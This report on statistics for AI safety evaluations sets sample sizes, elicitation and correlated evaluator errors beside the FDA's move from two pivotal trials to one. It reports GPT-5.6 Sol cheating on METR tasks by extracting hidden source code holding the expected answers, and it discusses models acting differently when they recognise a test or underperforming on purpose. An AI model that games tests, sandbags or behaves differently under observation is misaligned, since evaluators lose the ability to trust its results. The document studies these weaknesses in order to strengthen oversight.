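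The researchers planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to succeed. Under those assumptions, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power. The tasks were much harder than expected, and nine successes in total left little to compare. Hong and colleagues later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and they describe it as underpowered.

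By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would have needed about 440 people per group to have 90% power to detect that doubling. If the same trial had been repeated and the results combined, the chance of detecting it would still have been only a little over one half. Two underpowered studies can therefore be inadequate even when combined.

The trial did produce some signs that the models helped. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves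 less weight than the main result, but it makes it seem unlikely that the models gave no help at all.

For these participants and these models, the trial more or less rules out a threefold increase in the success rate, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. What a regulator should conclude therefore depends on the limit it had set.

A cheaper way to gain statistical power would be to measure how far participants get through the protocol, since many more reach an intermediate step than finish. Hong and colleagues recommend tracking such steps in future studies. The regulator would then have to judge whether getting further makes someone more dangerous even if they never produce a virus.

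### What more trials do not fix

A larger trial of the same design, with 440 people per group, would have measured more precisely what novices with little training can do, but it would not have shown what a determined attacker with months of practice could do. The participants had received just four hours of general training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

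Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out the most a model can do. If it is weak, 3,000 clean trials show only that weak methods don't work. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose weights anyone can download. Meta tested whether the model complied with harmful requests, but didn't account for users removing its safeguards through cheap additional training. Testing more requests of the same kind would not have measured that risk.

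Evaluators can check their elicitation with a positive control, a reference model already known to have the dangerous ability. If their methods bring out the ability in the reference model nine times in ten, a clean result on the new model is evidence that it lacks the ability. Kaur adds that the methods must also rarely flag safe models. Suppose a red-teaming campaign flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A clean result is nine times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. If the campaign instead flags 85% of safe models, a clean result is only one and a half times as likely. These rates are illustrative, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report the real ones. Without them, a regulator can't tell whether a clean result is strong evidence of safety or almost none.

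Good elicitation also requires more test tasks. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to develop their prompts and settings on one set of tasks and report results on another. The Network, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU, suggests as a starting point using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test. A laboratory that wants 300 final tasks would then have to prepare 1,000 to 1,500 in total. The Network notes that the percentages matter less when the laboratory has a very large number of tasks.

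Unrealistic tasks are another source of error that repetition doesn't reduce. A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate for requests like those in the test. That limit applies to other requests only if somebody can show that they are similar. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because most real users aren't attackers. Comparing the test prompts with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

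Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they believe nobody is watching. If a model refuses every dangerous request that looks like a test, a laboratory that sends it 3,000 such requests will learn very little about how it behaves with customers, however precisely it measures the refusal rate in tests.

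Scoring errors can be partly corrected. If an automated grader recognises only half of all harmful answers, 300 trials without a recorded failure rule out true failure rates above about 2%, instead of 1%. The laboratory can estimate the grader's miss rate by having people mark a sample of the answers, as the Network recommends. It cannot make this correction when experts disagree about what should count as a failure or a success.

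### One test with three results

METR (2026) could not get a usable measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June because of a disagreement of this kind. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. The suite it used had 228 tasks when METR (2026) described it in January, including 31 that would take people eight hours or more.

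GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The evaluation's result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to score such attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
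| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule has some merit. A model that cheats to get the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so counting that as a success overstates its programming skill. But it may well be able to do some of the tasks it cheated on, so scoring them all as failures could understate its skill. Leaving them out is a compromise, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. And if a regulator is worried about hacking, the ability to break a test's rules is itself relevant.

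If a regulator had set its limit at 50 hours, the model would have passed under METR's usual rule, with even the top of the confidence interval below the limit, but failed if cheating counted as success. Running each task ten more times would narrow the intervals, but the three estimates would still differ. A second laboratory that applied the same rule to the same tasks would probably have reproduced the 11.3-hour estimate without showing whether the rule was right.

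METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from other test scores that OpenAI shared, and from the long-term trend in AI abilities, that the model did not reach OpenAI's threshold for dangerous self-improvement. That conclusion may be sensible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement, and a regulator should know which kind of evidence it is relying on.

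### What "adequately powered" should mean

Statistical standards for AI evaluations are still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to calculate, where possible, how many test items they need, but sets no minimum. Its guidance also doesn't cover red-teaming and uplift studies, which supply much of the evidence on the most serious risks.

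Developers often don't publish enough for anyone else to do the calculation. Kaur looked at nine public reports on frontier models and found just one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the reports indicated how closely the trials were related. Developers already have most of these numbers, so a regulator could require them without adding much work.

Before the test begins, a regulator would have to choose the hazard, the failure rate to exclude, the level of confidence and the amount of elicitation. The hazard should be narrow enough for two graders to agree on whether it occurred, and the regulator should also decide in advance how to score cheating. In an uplift study, the regulator would choose an increase in people's success to exclude instead of a failure rate.

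The conventional 95% confidence level may be too low for catastrophic harms. Kaur considers a regulator that starts out undecided between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, and that regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. That regulator would need 915 trials without a failure, about three times the 299 needed to rule out a 1% rate at 95% confidence. For hazards so rare that no laboratory could run enough trials, Kaur recommends that evaluators say so and rely on other kinds of evidence.

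Elicitation is the hardest of the four to quantify. A starting point is Appendix 3.2 of the EU's Code, which, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires state-of-the-art methods that match what likely attackers could do. The time evaluators get with a model is a crude additional measure, but it can be checked. NPR reports that OpenAI gave the biology evaluator SecureBio four business days with its Astra model, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment as a result.

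A regulator could write the definition as follows:

*An evaluation is adequately powered for a stated hazard if a model at or above the stated failure rate would pass it no more than 5% of the time, after allowing for related trials, and if the evaluators used elicitation at least as strong as a stated attacker could manage and demonstrated it on a reference model known to be dangerous.*

In the nerve agent example, the hazard might be an answer that two chemists independently judge usable, and the failure rate to exclude might be one in 1,000 requests. The attacker might be a chemistry graduate with a month to spend and every publicly known method of getting round safeguards. The laboratory would then need to test 2,995 unrelated requests without a failure, or about 4,740 with one. If it has time for only 300 and sees no failures, it can still report that it has excluded a failure rate of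 1%, and the regulator can decide whether to accept that or pay for the other 2,695.

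## Why drug regulators asked for two trials and now ask for one

Drug regulators have weighed one large study against two smaller ones for over sixty years. For most of that time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expected at least two separate trials to show that a new drug worked. In February 2026 its leaders announced that one trial would normally be enough. An AI developer could reasonably ask why a model should need two outside evaluations when a drug taken by millions of people normally needs only one trial. The answer depends on what the second trial was for and what the FDA accepts in its place.

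### From two trials to one

Until 1962, a company selling a drug in the United States had to label it accurately and, from 1938, show that it was safe, but didn't have to prove that it worked. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments added that requirement in 1962 (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026, *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*). Companies needed "adequate and well-controlled" investigations, meaning studies that can separate a drug's effect from other influences, such as the placebo effect or a disease that clears up by itself. The law uses the plural "investigations" but gives no number, and the FDA took it to mean at least two trials.

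Congress loosened the standard in 1997 by allowing the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence", if the agency judges the two sufficient. Confirmatory evidence supports the trial's result but comes from something other than a second full trial, such as laboratory work showing that the drug acts on the cause of the disease.

The FDA used this freedom increasingly often. Earlier research cited by Narayan and colleagues found that about 81% of approvals in the mid-1990s had two pivotal trials (the trials on which an approval mainly rests), but only about 53% did by 2015 to 2017. Narayan and colleagues found that 59.1% of the new drugs approved in 2016 had three or more trials. By 2024 that share had fallen to 5.6%, and 69.4% of new drugs had just one. Cancer researchers had moved to single trials much earlier. Kristen Hege, a former executive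 at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, recalls in BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* that she debated the question with a colleague in the 1990s and has never run two trials for an approval since.

*One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, made one trial the default. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. The article partly described what the FDA already did, and mainly changed who has to make the case. According to *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, a company used to have to convince the FDA that a second trial was unnecessary or infeasible. Now the company can start from one trial, and the FDA has to ask for another if it wants one.

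Critics immediately pointed out that a journal article isn't formal guidance. The FDA followed the article in June 2026 with a revised draft of its guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), interprets the draft as treating the former exception as the normal route. The draft is a little more cautious. It presents one trial with confirmatory evidence as one of several approaches and lets FDA divisions recommend more trials.

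The draft isn't binding. Comments were due by September 22, 2026, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), and no final version seems to have appeared by early October. BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies* reports that both officials who wrote the February article have since left the agency. The 1997 law still lets the FDA ask for two trials, so their successors could return to the old default without new legislation.

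### The arithmetic of one trial against two

By convention, a drug trial succeeds if a useless drug would produce a result at least as good no more than 2.5% of the time. If two independent trials are required, a useless drug has a 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 0.0625%, chance of passing both. *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (Held, 2023) explains that this is the usual statistical justification for requiring two trials.

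Requiring a second trial also makes it harder for effective drugs to pass. If each trial has 90% power, an effective drug will succeed in both only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the FDA would turn away nearly one in five by chance.

A single trial with as many patients as the two together does better. Statisticians measure a trial's result by its z-score, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. The calculation then goes as follows:

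1. A useless drug has an average z-score of 0, and a trial succeeds at the 2.5% level if the score exceeds 1.96.
2. For 90% power, an effective drug must have an average z-score of 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24.
3. Doubling the number of patients multiplies that average by the square root of 2, which gives 4.58.
4. Holding the large trial to the stricter level of 0.0625% raises the score it needs from 1.96 to 3.23.
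5. The trial now fails only if its score falls more than 1.35 below the average, so it succeeds about 91% of the time.

| Design | Patients, compared with one ordinary trial | Chance that a useless drug succeeds | Chance that an effective drug succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary trial | 1 | 2.5% | 90% |
| Two ordinary trials, both of which must succeed | 2 | 0.0625% | 81% |
| One large trial at the stricter level | 2 | 0.0625% | 91% |
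| One medium trial at the stricter level | 1.6 | 0.0625% | 81% |

The last row shows that a single trial, larger than either of the two and held to a stricter threshold, could match the two-trial rule on both kinds of error with about a fifth fewer patients in total. Makary was therefore right to argue, in STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, that one suitably designed trial can have the same statistical power as two. But if the FDA dropped the second trial without changing the first, useless drugs would succeed 40 times as often.

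The June draft doesn't make the stricter threshold a general requirement. The FDA expects a single trial to be large enough to be convincing, and it may require a stricter threshold than the usual 2.5% when there was little reason beforehand to expect the drug to work. It may accept a looser one in other cases, such as some serious diseases without a good treatment.

### What a larger trial cannot replace

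A larger trial protects only against chance. Suppose the nurses in a pain trial can tell from a side effect which patients received the drug, and rate those patients' recovery more generously. A useless drug will then appear to work, and doubling the number of patients will make the false result more convincing.

A second trial helps guard against bias only if it differs from the first. In its draft, the FDA warns that two identical trials may share the same bias, and it considers positive results from two different designs more persuasive. It gives the example of a diabetes drug tested in one trial on patients who have only changed their diet and exercise, and in another on patients who already take two or three other medicines. Testing both groups also gives doctors more information about who will benefit.

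Two trials can also show that a drug works in one setting but not in another. Under the two-trial rule, such a drug has at most a 2.5% chance of success, because the trial in the setting where it doesn't work would have to give a false positive. Held points out that pooling the data removes this protection, since one very good result can outweigh a second that showed no effect or even an effect in the wrong direction.

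Held recommends a compromise called Edgington's method, which requires the two trials' p-values to add up to no more than 0.035. A trial's p-value is the probability that a useless drug would do at least as well. Results of 0.002 and 0.03 would pass even though the second misses the usual limit of 0.025, while two results of 0.02 would fail despite meeting that limit. The chance that a useless drug succeeds stays at 0.0625%, while an effective drug's chance rises by 3 to 5 percentage points in Held's simulations. An AI regulator with two laboratory reports could use a similar rule, so that a narrow miss in one report wouldn't automatically disqualify a model that did very well in the other.

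### The case for making one trial the default

Prasad and Makary's argument has five premises:

1. The two-trial rule protects mainly against chance, and it works best when companies test inert substances.
2. Companies now understand how most of their drugs work and can check this with biochemical and intermediate measurements, so they rarely test inert substances.
3. A second trial doesn't help if both trials are badly designed, for instance because they compare the new drug with an outdated treatment.
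4. FDA reviewers have limited time and can examine one trial more closely than two.
5. A second trial is expensive and delays useful drugs. They estimate the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million.

The second premise matters most. If companies test 1,000 drugs and only 100 work, one ordinary trial each produces about 90 true successes and 22 false ones, so one success in five is false. A second trial would remove nearly all the false successes. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs work, one trial each produces 450 true successes and about 12 false ones, so fewer than 3% are false. Good biological knowledge can therefore provide much of the protection against false successes that a second trial would. It can't do so for a drug whose biology is poorly understood, and the FDA's draft allows for this by tying the required threshold to the probability, before the trial, that the drug works.

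The main example given for accepting limited evidence is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it improved patients' blood counts. Scientists understood very well how it worked, and national death rates from the disease later fell sharply. The example shows that accepting limited evidence can be the right decision, but imatinib is a famous success. To know how often such decisions turn out well, we'd have to look at all the drugs approved in this way.

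The third premise is true, but it is a reason to demand good trials however many there are, so it doesn't support requiring one instead of two. The fourth is plausible, though the article offers no evidence that reviewers catch more errors when they read only one trial.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. Gibson Dunn estimates that a second pivotal trial costs $50 million to $500 million and adds two to four years. *From Signal to Certainty*, a 2026 article in favour of two trials for the lung disease COPD, gives a median of about $19 million per pivotal trial. Even $19 million is a serious expense for a small company.

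Prasad and Makary would still ask for a second trial if a drug's mechanism is unclear or unspecific, or if the drug acts in many different ways. They would also ask for one if the first trial had a weakness, such as measuring a short-term, unstable or surrogate outcome (a surrogate is a stand-in, such as tumour size, for what patients care about, such as living longer). The June draft adds trials that left out part of the population likely to take the drug, or that were too small to judge its safety.

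### What the critics object to

Aaron Kesselheim, a professor of medicine at Harvard, told STAT in December 2025 that the FDA's one-trial plan would only lower the expectation of high-quality trials, and called it "self disempowerment". The FDA could already accept one trial when two were impractical. Makary replied that the agency wasn't lowering its standards, and it can still ask for more trials. But Kesselheim has a point about bargaining power, because a reviewer who wants a second trial must now justify the request to a company with an incentive to resist it.

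Harpreet Singh, a former head of one of the FDA's cancer divisions, told BioSpace that even a large, well-run trial in a common disease such as diabetes or high cholesterol may not show all the benefits and risks for such varied patients. The FDA largely concedes this in its draft, which lists unrepresentative trials among those that may need a second. The draft also lets the company propose a better single trial instead, which seems fair if the only problem is who took part.

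Others objected to how the FDA had made the change. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, complained in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that a two-page opinion article didn't explain who had been consulted or what data lay behind the decision. Former commissioner Robert Califf found the article's criteria reasonable but too brief for a policy. He added that many of the large heart trials he had worked on had each essentially met the statistical standard of two trials. The June draft addresses part of this complaint by setting out what a single trial must look like.

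Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubts that the official number of trials matters much if the FDA doesn't apply its standards consistently. In Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (2026), it notes that the FDA approved a new use of the drug leucovorin in March 2026 without a trial, based on published case reports and the agency's own literature review. Over the previous eight months, the agency had rejected or refused to review about 20 drugs for rare diseases. A default that leaves so much to officials' judgement is only as reliable as that judgement, though these cases don't show that two trials are better than one.

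### What happened to drugs approved on one trial

If the FDA had been wrong to rely on single trials, later studies should have shown it. In *Postapproval studies of drugs initially approved by the FDA*, Pease, Krumholz and colleagues (2017) looked for later studies of 117 drugs that the FDA had approved for 123 uses between 2005 and 2012 based on a single pivotal trial, surrogate outcomes or both.

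The researchers found no later controlled study for 43 of the 123 uses. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that, a median of 5.5 years after approval, fewer than a third of the drugs approved on a single trial had a published randomised trial showing that they worked better than a comparison treatment. The researchers stressed, in a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA drug approvals on limited evidence*, that the usual problem was missing or unpublished studies, not negative results.

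So we can't conclude that most of these drugs were useless. The study also didn't compare them with drugs approved on two trials, so it's hard to say whether a second trial before approval would have prevented many mistakes. But the study gives good reason to doubt any promise to confirm a result after approval, because a maker has little to gain from another test once its product is on sale.

Some evidence suggests that first results tend to be too optimistic. *An urgent call to raise the bar in oncology* cites research in which the benefits of breast, lung and prostate cancer drugs shrank when later data from the same trials came in. It also cites an analysis of 17 cancer trials in which about half the results would have lost statistical significance if just two patients had had different outcomes.

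This optimism can also weaken the second study. *Combining Evidence from Clinical Trials in Conditional or Accelerated Approval* (2021) treats a trial run after approval as the second trial and warns that it may be too small if its planners assume the first trial measured the effect correctly. They should plan for a smaller effect, which means recruiting more patients. An AI regulator that accepts a model now and expects a second evaluation after release would have to set a deadline, a minimum size and a penalty for missing either.

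### Whether the argument carries over to AI models

None of these writers discusses AI, so the comparison that follows applies their criteria to a case they didn't consider.

The two-trial rule was about whether a drug works, while an AI safety evaluation tests whether a model is dangerous. The FDA judges drug safety separately and covers most of it in other guidance. The agency does warn in its draft that a trial can be large enough to show a benefit but too small or too short to show that the drug is safe, in which case the company may need a larger, longer or additional trial. A developer that cites the one-trial default is therefore relying on a standard for effectiveness, which is less relevant to AI safety than the standard for drug safety.

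The same arithmetic works for AI models, provided that the regulator starts by assuming the model is unsafe. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 0.25% chance of getting through 598 independent requests without a failure, whether one laboratory sends them all or two send 299 each. Chance is usually a smaller problem for AI than for drugs, because sending another 299 requests costs far less than recruiting another 299 patients. Weak elicitation, unrealistic tasks and faulty grading are bigger worries.

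The mechanism behind an AI model's behavior is usually unknown. Developers know how they trained a model, but nobody can yet inspect a large model and list the dangerous tasks it could do. A general-purpose model also does thousands of unrelated things, so it closely resembles the drugs with unclear or multiple mechanisms for which Prasad and Makary would still want two trials. The mechanism can be clearer for narrower safety claims. If a developer puts a filter in front of its model to block questions about nerve agents, evaluators can at least find out what the filter blocks and why.

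An AI safety evaluation can have a control group. In Hong and colleagues' biology trial, the control group had only the internet. In a test of the model alone, a reference model known to be dangerous can serve as the control.

In a drug trial, the company has to choose the endpoint, the outcome that will decide success, before it sees the results. With little extra work, a regulator could likewise require AI evaluators to file their scoring rules before they get access to the model, including how they will treat cheating of the kind METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol. But even a well-chosen endpoint will nearly always be a surrogate for the actual harm. For example, evaluators can test whether a model finds a hidden piece of text in a practice network, but they can't have it break into a hospital's computers. Surrogate outcomes are another of Prasad and Makary's reasons for asking for a second trial.

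The expense of a second test is the weakest reason for requiring only one evaluation of an AI model. A second drug trial can take years, while most AI evaluations take days or weeks, except for large trials with human participants. The FDA's ethical objection to a second trial also mostly doesn't apply. A second drug trial may leave some patients without a treatment already shown to save lives, but nobody goes untreated while a laboratory tests a model again. The public may still lose something if the release has to wait.

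A single drug trial can also involve much more work than a single AI evaluation. The FDA expects a persuasive single trial to cover a broad population at multiple sites, and the average late-stage trial enrols about 630 patients, according to *From Signal to Certainty*. SecureBio had four business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra. An evaluation that short is closer to one hospital's contribution to a drug trial than to the whole trial.

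### What could count as confirmatory evidence for a model

Under the FDA's draft, the weaker the confirmatory evidence, the more persuasive the single trial has to be. The strongest confirmatory evidence normally comes from other well-controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. Most types of confirmatory evidence for drugs have a rough counterpart for AI models.

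| Evidence for a drug | Possible counterpart for a model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of the same drug in a related disease | Tests of the same model for a related hazard | A model's skill can vary greatly between similar tasks |
| Trials of other drugs in the same class | Evaluations of earlier models with similar training and safeguards | A more capable model may have abilities that earlier ones lacked |
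| Knowledge of how the drug acts | Proof that the developer removed dangerous material from the training data | The model may work out the missing facts or look them up |
| Early, small trials | The developer's own tests during training | The developer decides what to test and report |
| Records of how untreated patients fare | Records of what people achieve without AI | They don't show what the model adds |
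| Data from ordinary medical practice | Logs and incident reports from a limited release | Skilled attackers hide, and rare disasters may not show up in time |

The most useful counterpart may be a test of the easier steps that lead to a dangerous task. If a model can't explain how to keep cells alive in a dish, it's unlikely to guide a novice through making a virus. Failure on the easier steps would help explain why the model failed the full task, much as a blood test can help explain why patients on a drug recovered. But the test works only for models well below the danger limit, and it doesn't measure safeguards. It would also be misleading if the model deliberately underperformed on both the easier steps and the full task.

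Under an FDA rule, records of untreated patients used to confirm a trial should be separate from any data that served as the trial's control group. A similar rule would suit AI evaluations. A developer couldn't confirm an outside laboratory's result with its own run of the same questions and the same grader. Developers would also have to hand over unfavourable results, as the FDA expects drug companies to do. If an earlier model from the same developer had failed a similar test, the regulator would need to know that before counting the rest of the model family as evidence of safety.

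## When several evaluations share the same error

A second evaluation reduces false acceptances only if it catches hazards that the first one missed. If two laboratories tend to overlook the same hazards, the regulator learns little more from both reports than it would from one.

### The arithmetic of correlated misses

Two evaluators who each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time will both miss it 4% of the time if their errors are unrelated. If their errors are related, the chance that both miss it is

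*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance that one evaluator misses the ability and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12, or 12%. The second evaluator then cuts the risk of a miss from 20% to 12% instead of to 4%.

Once the first evaluator has missed the ability, the second also misses it 60% of the time (0.12 ÷ 0.2). A much less accurate evaluator, which missed 60% of hazards for reasons unrelated to the first evaluator's, would add just as much protection. One that missed 40% for unrelated reasons would add more, because the chance that both miss a hazard would be only 8% (0.2 × 0.4). So a regulator shouldn't automatically choose the most accurate second evaluator it can find.

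Statisticians often express the loss as an effective number of evaluations. If every pair among *k* evaluations has the same correlation *ρ*, the average of their results is as precise as the average of

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. The denominator is the same design effect that turned 300 related prompts into about 55.

| Evaluations | Effective number at correlation 0.1 | At correlation 0.5 | At correlation 0.8 |
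|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 1.67 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| Limit that no number reaches | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

As *k* grows, the effective number of evaluations approaches 1/*ρ* but never reaches it. At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred evaluations are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Two evaluations with a correlation of 0.1 have the same effective number as ten with a correlation of 0.5.

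The formula describes how precise an average is, while a regulator usually wants to know how likely it is that every evaluator missed the hazard. With three or more evaluators, that likelihood depends on why their errors are related. Suppose that in half of all cases the evaluators rely on a shared component, such as one grading model, and all get the same answer, which is wrong one time in five. In the other half, each evaluator is also wrong one time in five, but their errors are unrelated. The correlation is again 0.5, and two evaluators both miss the hazard 12% of the time. Three all miss it 10.4% of the time, and adding more evaluators can't bring the figure below 10%, because the shared component misleads all of them in 10% of cases.

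When a flag from either of two evaluators is enough for rejection, unrelated errors also cause the regulator to reject more safe models, because an evaluator with new ways of finding hazards will raise false alarms that the other doesn't. If each evaluator wrongly flags a safe model 10% of the time, the regulator rejects 19% of safe models when the errors are unrelated and 14.5% when they have a correlation of 0.5.

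All these correlations are illustrative. To measure the real correlation, someone would have to give several laboratories the same models, each with a known dangerous ability, and record which abilities each laboratory missed. Software engineers ran a similar experiment about forty years ago.

### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces the idea to 1978 and says interest has revived now that language models can produce extra versions cheaply. If one of three versions fails, the other two can outvote it. If each version fails once in 1,000 runs and the failures are unrelated, a given pair will fail together once in a million runs.

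Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether the failures are unrelated. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification, and the researchers told them not to discuss the project with one another.

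Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a shared set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program that had already undergone several million tests.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been unrelated. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

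Some pairs did far worse than that. One Virginia program failed 323 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. If their failures had been unrelated, we would expect both to fail on the same test less than once in the million tests. Instead, the Irvine program failed all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed. The correlation between their failures is about 0.59, which makes the two programs worth about 1.26 independent ones.

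Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but can give different answers on a computer with limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused any of the shared faults.

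The programs came from two universities, but in the preliminary analysis every common fault appeared in programs from both. Experience didn't prevent shared faults either, since the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others.

The researchers offered two possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be difficult for everyone, so people who have never met make the same mistakes. Alternatively, ordinary testing may catch unusual faults more easily and leave the common ones behind. The second explanation is a particular concern with AI models because developers test and repair them before outsiders see them. The remaining hazards may be the ones that standard methods tend to miss, in which case outside evaluators who use those methods will tend to miss them too.

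The programs in the experiment were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They concluded only that a system built from several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the technique attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it. Even this limited finding matters when deciding how many evaluations to require, because it shows that working separately doesn't guarantee separate errors.

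NASA researchers Butler and Finelli later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that versions of extremely reliable software fail independently, because failures are too rare to observe. AI evaluators may be easier to study because they probably miss more. If two laboratories each miss 20 of 100 known hazards, they should share about four misses if their errors are unrelated and about 12 if the correlation is 0.5. One experiment of that size could usually distinguish the two cases. The expensive part would be preparing 100 models or tasks with hazards that the organisers know about and the laboratories don't.

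### What AI evaluations have in common

Until somebody runs that experiment, a regulator can at least look for causes of error that its evaluators share. Public benchmarks are the easiest to spot. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that nine members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ran together, some of which used Intercode, a public set of 79 hacking puzzles. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any laboratory that used the same instructions would have had the same error in its test.

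In another puzzle, both models failed all ten attempts. The models couldn't download a file that staff could open in an ordinary web browser, so the test environment was probably at fault. A keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The puzzles could still be solved in other ways, which Seah and colleagues think a more capable model would probably have found. But these errors make a model look less able than it is, so if two laboratories share them, a regulator will get two reports that are more reassuring than they should be.

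Evaluators also often work under the same restrictions. Charnock and colleagues describe how outsiders commonly get only "black-box" access, so they can send requests and read the answers but can't examine the model's internal workings. Ordinary safeguards left on during testing can hide what the model is able to do, and limits on the number of requests can keep the sample too small. If a developer gives three laboratories the same restricted access, all three will miss an ability that appears only after additional training, however different their questions are.

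Elicitation tools spread much the same way. The AI Security Institute writes its tests in Inspect, software it created and gives away to other evaluators. In the Network's exercise, the British, European and Australian teams used a version of the Cybench benchmark and accompanying agents, both from the American government's AI standards centre. An agent here is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task step by step. Sharing such tools saves work and makes results easier to compare, but if the shared agent stops too early or misreads a tool's output, every team that uses it will underestimate the model.

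Automated graders may be the most serious shared cause of error, because their mistakes can affect every task at once. In the part of the Network's exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two language models judged whether an agent had behaved safely. People then judged the same behaviour on a separate sheet but could consult the models' verdicts. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the people in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23% and 28%.

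The grading models were usually too lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but a grading model sometimes marked it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished. Both models were more lenient than people in most languages and stricter in Mandarin Chinese, so two laboratories that use different grading models may still make related errors. The Mandarin annotators may also have been more lenient than the others, which would make both models appear stricter in that language.

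Two evaluators could easily hire the same contractor to build their simulated networks or write their tasks, because specialists are scarce. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. If a shared contractor configured a network wrongly, both evaluations would contain the mistake, even though different organisations ran them.

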